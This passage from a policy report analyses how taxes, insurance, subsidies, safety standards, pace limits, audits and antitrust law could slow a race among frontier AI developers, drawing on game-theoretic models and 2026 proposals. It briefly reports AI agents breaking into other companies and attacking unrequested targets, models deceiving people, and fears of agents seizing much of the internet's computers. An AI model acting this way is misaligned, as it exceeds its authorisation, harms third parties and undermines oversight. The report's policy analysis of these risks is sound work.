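Charging developers for the risk in advance could discourage them from rushing to deploy. In the earlier example from Tan's model, if the first to deploy had to pay a premium of $0.5 trillion, both rivals would rush only once AGI was worth $3 trillion, instead of $2 trillion. But insurers can't sell credible cover for losses greater than their own capital, and no premium can compensate people for extinction. For risks that large, an insurer is useful mainly because it can inspect a system and refuse to cover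 it if it is dangerous. The government would have to make it illegal to deploy without cover for that refusal to block deployment.

### Taxing compute and subsidising safety

A tax on computing power can slow the race where a deductible profits tax fails to, because it makes going faster more expensive. Suppose three developers compete by buying chips, and a tax doubles what they pay for each one. In the simple contest, they still spend $4 trillion in total, but $2 trillion of it now goes to the government and they buy half as many chips. Each developer's chance of winning and expected profit stay the same.

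That assumes chip makers don't cut their prices. While factories can't meet demand, Nvidia could cut its prices to offset much of the tax and still sell every chip it can get made. The amount of computing would then stay the same, at least until Nvidia's lower profits discouraged investment in new factories. Even halving the number of chips would slow progress only a little, since halving research compute adds about four months in Gan's scenario.

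The tax also falls on safety research and on services to customers, which use the same chips. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model rivals that divide their spending between performance and safety. If the rivals are alike, a higher compute price makes them safer only when extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. They also find that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the danger, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can increase it.

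What the government taxes matters as much as the rate. Ramzanali lists taxes on data centres, chips, cloud computing and tokens, the units of text that models process. A token tax would apply each time a customer used a model. If it made customers use less AI, developers might use the spare chips to train the next model, the opposite of what supporters of a slower race would want. In practice, American policy mostly makes computing cheaper. Many states exempt data centres from sales tax or reduce their property tax.

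Subsidies for safety work have a political advantage because companies rarely oppose them. But Gan's model shows how racing developers could offset part of the benefit. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Developers would then find speed less dangerous and put 61 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. They would also offset part of the benefit of a rule that made every developer put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5. They would devote all the rest to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54 percent. That is a large improvement, but a common rule on speed would reduce the risk much more.

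For everyday errors, Tsoy compares fines, subsidies and minimum safety standards in a market where one provider sells an AI model to competing businesses such as travel agencies. In this analysis, a standard never reduces total safety work, whereas in an earlier one by Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard could. But a standard may not increase safety work either. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety training and the provider supplies 30, so the agency adds 70. If a standard requires the provider to supply 60, the agency adds only 40 and its chatbot is no safer. The standard may still save money, because the provider's training serves every agency.

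A standard makes the chatbots safer only if it is above the level that companies would reach anyway. If it is too strict, agencies may give up the chatbot or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents also lead to more safety work, but they lower profits. Subsidies increase both safety work and profits, but taxpayers have to pay for them, and total safety work rises only if the money goes to whoever would do the next unit of training. In the example, paying the provider for a little more training would just let the agencies do less. These results assume perfect enforcement and are a guide to regulating chatbots that give bad advice, not systems that might escape control.

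### What one country can do alone

The United States could apply most of these measures to the leading developers without other countries' agreement, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American. A smaller country can tax or sue a developer for what it does there, but the developer might respond by leaving. Even the United States can't change the incentives of a Chinese developer with no American customers or assets. If it halved the profits its own companies could expect, foreign rivals would still have as much to gain as before.

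| Proposal | What it changes | Can one country adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Profits tax with full deductions | Who gets the profit, but not the reason to race | Yes, though companies may move profits abroad |
| Tax on exceptional profits, with limited deductions | Size of the prize | Yes, for companies it can tax |
| Windfall clause | Size of the prize, if companies value the donations | Needs no government, but every leading developer must sign |
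| Public stake without votes | Who gets the profit | Yes, for companies based there |
| Public control of every developer | Who decides, and the reward for beating a rival | Yes, for companies based there |
| Immediate publication of capability findings | Reward for being first | Not safely, because foreign rivals can read them |
| Strict liability and damages for near misses | Cost of causing harm | Yes, for companies with assets there |
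| Compulsory insurance | Cost of taking risks, before any harm occurs | Yes, for companies that deploy AI there |
| Compute tax | Cost of speed | Partly, because developers can rent chips abroad |
| Safety subsidies | Cost of precautions | Yes |
| Minimum safety standards | Least safety work a company can do | Yes, for models sold there |

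## Proposals to limit the pace for all developers

A developer that slows down alone bears the whole commercial cost, while its rivals benefit from the added safety and become more likely to capture the profits from advanced AI. A limit on pace that binds every developer removes this disadvantage because nobody falls behind by obeying it. This gives companies that want to slow down a reason to ask governments to restrain their rivals too.

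### One careful developer compared with a rule for all

In a scenario with three developers and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan compares one developer slowing down alone with a rule that limits all three. If one developer cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its rivals still devote 35 percent of theirs to it, down from 50, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If a rule holds all three to 0.06 percent, the chance falls to 6 percent.

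The table also shows the expected value of each developer's business, calculated from Gan's formulas and scaled so that its value in an unrestricted race is 100.

| | Chance of catastrophe | First developer's business | Each rival's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first slows down | 57% | 80 | 210 |
| All three obey the rule | 6% | 330 | 330 |

If one developer slows down alone, its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in 100. The lower danger makes up for part of that loss, but its business still loses a fifth of its value, while the value of each rival's business more than doubles. Under the common rule, all three developers gain, mainly because their businesses are much more likely to survive.

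In this model, a promise by all three developers to go slowly would not hold without enforcement, because each could still gain by speeding up. But if only one developer slowed down, the chance of catastrophe would still fall by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction under the rule.

The inputs are again illustrative. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule that is best for the developers lowers that chance to 3.8 percent.

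### How the idea spread in 2026

Amodei was already asking for stronger rules in June. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

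The statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

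Amodei went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

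Amodei said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI might behave. Current models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thought an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

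*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The endorsements committed no one to anything. A chief executive who expects the government to refuse a common rule can endorse it without expecting to be bound by it, and the White House soon rejected the idea.

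### What the White House Accord leaves out

The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as four layers of control:

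- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's text allows for later laws. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

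In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. It could reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but faster racing would offset part of the benefit. If every developer put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent.

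Even so, a reduction of about 21 points is more than a single developer achieves by nearly stopping its research. But the accord doesn't require that or any other specific amount of safety work.

Gan's calculation also can't show how well the audits would work. If an auditor found a serious flaw and the directors held the AI model back until engineers had fixed it, the audit would slow development in a way the calculation omits. If auditors missed the flaw, their approval might make a company too confident. Outsiders may never learn which happened, because the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

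### The five principles and Anthropic's first steps

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for legislation. Parekh explains what they would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment:** a company would assess a frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both training and release.
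- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside each company with the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** a company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Unlike the accord, the second, fourth and fifth principles could slow development directly. Anthropic, acting alone, also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

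Anthropic was publicly traded by then, and its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for a delay of at least six weeks. They may have expected the delay to be short, or hoped that a law would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

### How to check a limit, and what a violator gains

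A limit lasts only if the others can tell when someone breaks it. The table covers the main proposals.

| Proposal | How outsiders could check it | What a violator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on research computing | Read records of what the chips are running | A lead over everyone who obeys |
| Waiting period for new models | Check which model does the research | Earlier help with the next model |
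| Capability threshold | Test models during training and before release | Time that its rivals spend on safety |
| Cap on each company's risk | Examine the evidence that its work is safe | Permission to go faster, by understating the danger |
| Merger of developers | Follow company filings | A company that stays out can keep racing |
| Cautious public developer | Inspect its budget and research | Its managers gain prestige by racing after all |
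| Promise to help the leader | See whether the company has stopped competing | Its own chance of the prize |
| Agreement between countries | Track chips and power use, and send inspectors | A national lead |

Most of these checks need someone inside the company, because outsiders can't easily see what its chips are doing. An embedded evaluator could compare the company's plans with its computing records and ask engineers about any discrepancies.

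Amodei models this on the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator earning a fifth of that would have good reason to please a potential employer.

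The November proposal addresses part of this problem by legally requiring evaluators. A compulsory fee on developers could also fund a public inspectorate, as bank fees fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. That would stop a company from choosing its own inspectors, though the company's salaries would still tempt them. Karpf quotes another critic's view that METR lacks real independence from Anthropic. METR's severe review of Anthropic's risk report the following month suggests that an outside group can criticise a company that gives it access, but METR could not make Anthropic act on the criticism.

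### Limiting the computing that goes into research

Gan's common rule caps the share of compute that each developer may use for capability research. The cap has to be very low to change the date much, because the number of chips keeps growing. Under Gan's formulas, the share would have to fall from 50 percent to 3.4 percent to double the dangerous period from 18 to 36 months. If regulators instead froze the amount of research compute at its starting level, the period would last about 32 months.

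A strict cap also makes cheating more profitable. The next table uses Gan's formulas to show the results if one developer secretly breaks the rule and the other two never respond.

| Share of compute the rule allows | Share the violator uses | Violator's chance of the prize | Change in the expected value of its business | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 5% | 88% | +71% | Rises from 6% to 19% |
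| 0.06% | 50% | 96% | +41% | Rises from 6% to 39% |
| 7.7% | 50% | 55% | +6% | Rises from 47% to 59% |

Under the strict rule, a developer gains more from modest cheating than from racing at full speed. A developer that cheats with 5 percent of its compute finishes about three years before the others, with less risk of destroying its own business. Modest cheating would also be easier to hide, because an inspector who checked only whether most of the chips were serving customers would not detect it.

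The milder rule leaves much more danger but gives developers little reason to break it. Regulators could start with that rule and tighten the limit as inspections improved. Fines would also discourage cheating. Under the strict rule, if a developer expects to gain $700 billion by cheating and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $1.4 trillion to make obeying more profitable. Few companies could pay that, so regulators would need the power to shut down the project or take away its chips.

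### Making a new model wait before it improves the next

Amodei's speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He proposes a waiting period because a complete ban would be hard to define, since companies have used AI for years to write code and filter data.

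The wait delays the next model by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the old model. Suppose the next model takes 180 days to develop with the old model's help and 120 days with the new model's. A 90-day wait then adds 30 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, the same wait would add 81 days. The rule therefore slows development only slightly while AI contributes little to research, and much more once AI does most of the research.

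Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would add about five days in the first case. Safety and security researchers can still use the new model during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before people lose control and that no progress happens during each wait. Humanity would then gain 84 days, or only 28 if work continued with the old model, as in the example.

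Häggström thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Gan's figures give this view some support, because they show that one developer's restraint substantially lowers the risk. They also show how much a company would give up by following Häggström's advice, and why Amodei wants the longer wait to apply to everyone.

### Advancing only with evidence of safety

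Limits on chips or dates apply equally to careful and careless developers. A capability threshold can allow developers with better safeguards to go further. This approach resembles the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study, in which companies advance only as fast as safety research allows.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's main scenario, proposes a version based on safety cases, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Outside assessors would use them to estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would cap that risk. In the group's worked example, this scheme reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. That estimate is the group's judgement, and Gan uses it as an input.

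The cap on each company's risk must be much lower than the total risk that society will accept. If three companies each have an independent 16 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 41 percent. To keep the total at 6 percent, each company would have to stay at about 2 percent.

A risk cap rewards useful safety research, because a company that makes its models safer can develop them faster. But assessors can't yet reliably tell a 2 percent risk from a 16 percent risk. If a company only has to offer a plausible estimate, it will gain by offering a low one, but if it has to prove that the risk is below 2 percent, the cap may stop development until researchers find better methods. The burden of proof the government sets could therefore matter more than the level of the cap.

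### Fewer racers, or a cautious one

Mergers between developers could also slow the race and reduce its danger, since more rivals mean more racing in both *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and Gan's main scenario. A single merged developer would have no rival to beat, but its customers would have no alternative supplier and its owners would have enormous power.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. Because it doesn't need to make a profit, it can spend more on safety and hold back a dangerous model. But if a government creates it by taking chips and staff from existing companies, those companies each have less left for safety. Buying one of three existing developers would avoid adding a competitor. If that developer then nearly stopped its capability research while the other two kept racing, the chance of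 catastrophe would still be 57 percent, based on Gan's estimate for one restrained developer.

In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise offered a way to reduce the number of competing developers without a merger or government intervention. If the leading developer's closest rival joined it, the leader would have less reason to skimp on safety.

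OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether another project was close enough and careful enough for its promise to apply. If it thought it still had a 40 percent chance of winning a $6 trillion prize, keeping the promise would cost it $2.4 trillion in expected value. It would not have to keep the promise if it took an optimistic view of its own chances or a low view of the leader's safety work. A contract could leave that judgement to an independent panel, though investors might be unwilling to fund a company that had signed one.

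### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Some critics think that the developers want protection from competition more than safety. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

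How far this objection applies depends on the design of the limit. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a rule halves everyone's speed. The follower now needs a year to get where the leader already is, so the lead doubles, which can make being first more valuable. If the leader instead has to stop at a capability threshold, the follower can catch up in six months, which can make being first less valuable.

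Testing and paperwork can also keep out small companies that can't afford them. Amodei's proposals would spare most newcomers because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full cost just as it was becoming a serious competitor.

Karpf makes the related objection that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would force its rivals to adopt practices it already has. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks commercial ambition comes first. He also thinks an industry should not design its own supervision, and would rather see existing agencies enforce the law aggressively.

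The proposals in Amodei's November essay would give outsiders more power than those Karpf criticised. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free in most areas to set stricter safety rules than the federal government, and that obeying a new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either. But Congress could drop those parts and keep the ones that suit the leading companies.

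### When an agreement to slow down becomes illegal

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product, even if each could legally do so alone. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public support for the same essay does not prove an agreement, but a court could take a very different view of meetings at which companies discussed release dates.

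The possible damages are large enough to deter a cautious company. Suppose 50 million subscribers each miss improvements worth $2 a month for a year while paying the same price. They would lose $1.2 billion, and American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their loss, or $3.6 billion.

Courts judge many kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs how much the cooperation harms competition against how much it helps. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies this approach to qualifying research ventures and standards bodies. A shared method for testing models would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to delay all releases until a set date.

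For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether a coordinated slowdown needs special treatment under antitrust law. Nearly all opposed an exemption written by Congress, and many wanted guidance from regulators. For example, a company could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. One expert pointed to industries that had used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

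Another warned that courts may be unable to count safety as a benefit at all. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. If judges applied that reasoning to AI, developers could lose in court even if everyone accepted that their agreement made a catastrophe less likely.

A limit set by federal law would avoid much of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. American law also generally protects competitors who lobby together for a law. Developers therefore need an exemption mainly if they want to set the pace themselves. People who distrust the developers' motives can support a limit set by law and still oppose the exemption.

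### The cost of later benefits

Any effective limit would delay some benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a rule delayed such cures by a year, people would die who could have been saved, even if the rule worked as planned.

Chips that developers can't use for research can serve customers instead. If Gan's milder rule cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute and safety work stayed at 5 percent, the share left for customers would rise from 45 to about 87 percent. People could use existing models much more but would wait longer for better ones. For example, a hospital could benefit from the extra capacity immediately, but a patient whose cure depended on a more capable model would have to wait longer.

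Some supporters of fast progress also favour a limit. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if an accident would lead to a long ban. Suppose an accident would delay the benefits of AI by five years, and a speed limit would delay them by one year but lower the chance of an accident from 40 to 15 percent. The limit would then prevent 1.25 years of delay on average, slightly more than the year it adds. If it lowered the chance only to 30 percent, it would prevent half a year of delay, and someone who cared only about speed should oppose it.

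### Developers in other countries

A national law can't bind developers abroad, so a limit could shrink the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and a waiting period that added 30 days to each model would use up all of it after six models.

Amodei therefore combines a domestic limit with tighter export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese developers without their consent. But a government that is trying to hold China back will find it harder to persuade China to accept inspectors. Nolan reports that some experts favour a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, in which both sides accept limits and can verify them. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September is much more limited, though it would give them some practice in exchanging information about dangerous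 systems.

A domestic law could also be conditional. For example, it might require American developers to slow down only while they were at least six months ahead of Chinese developers. That would limit what the United States could lose, but it would also loosen the safety rules when the race was closest.
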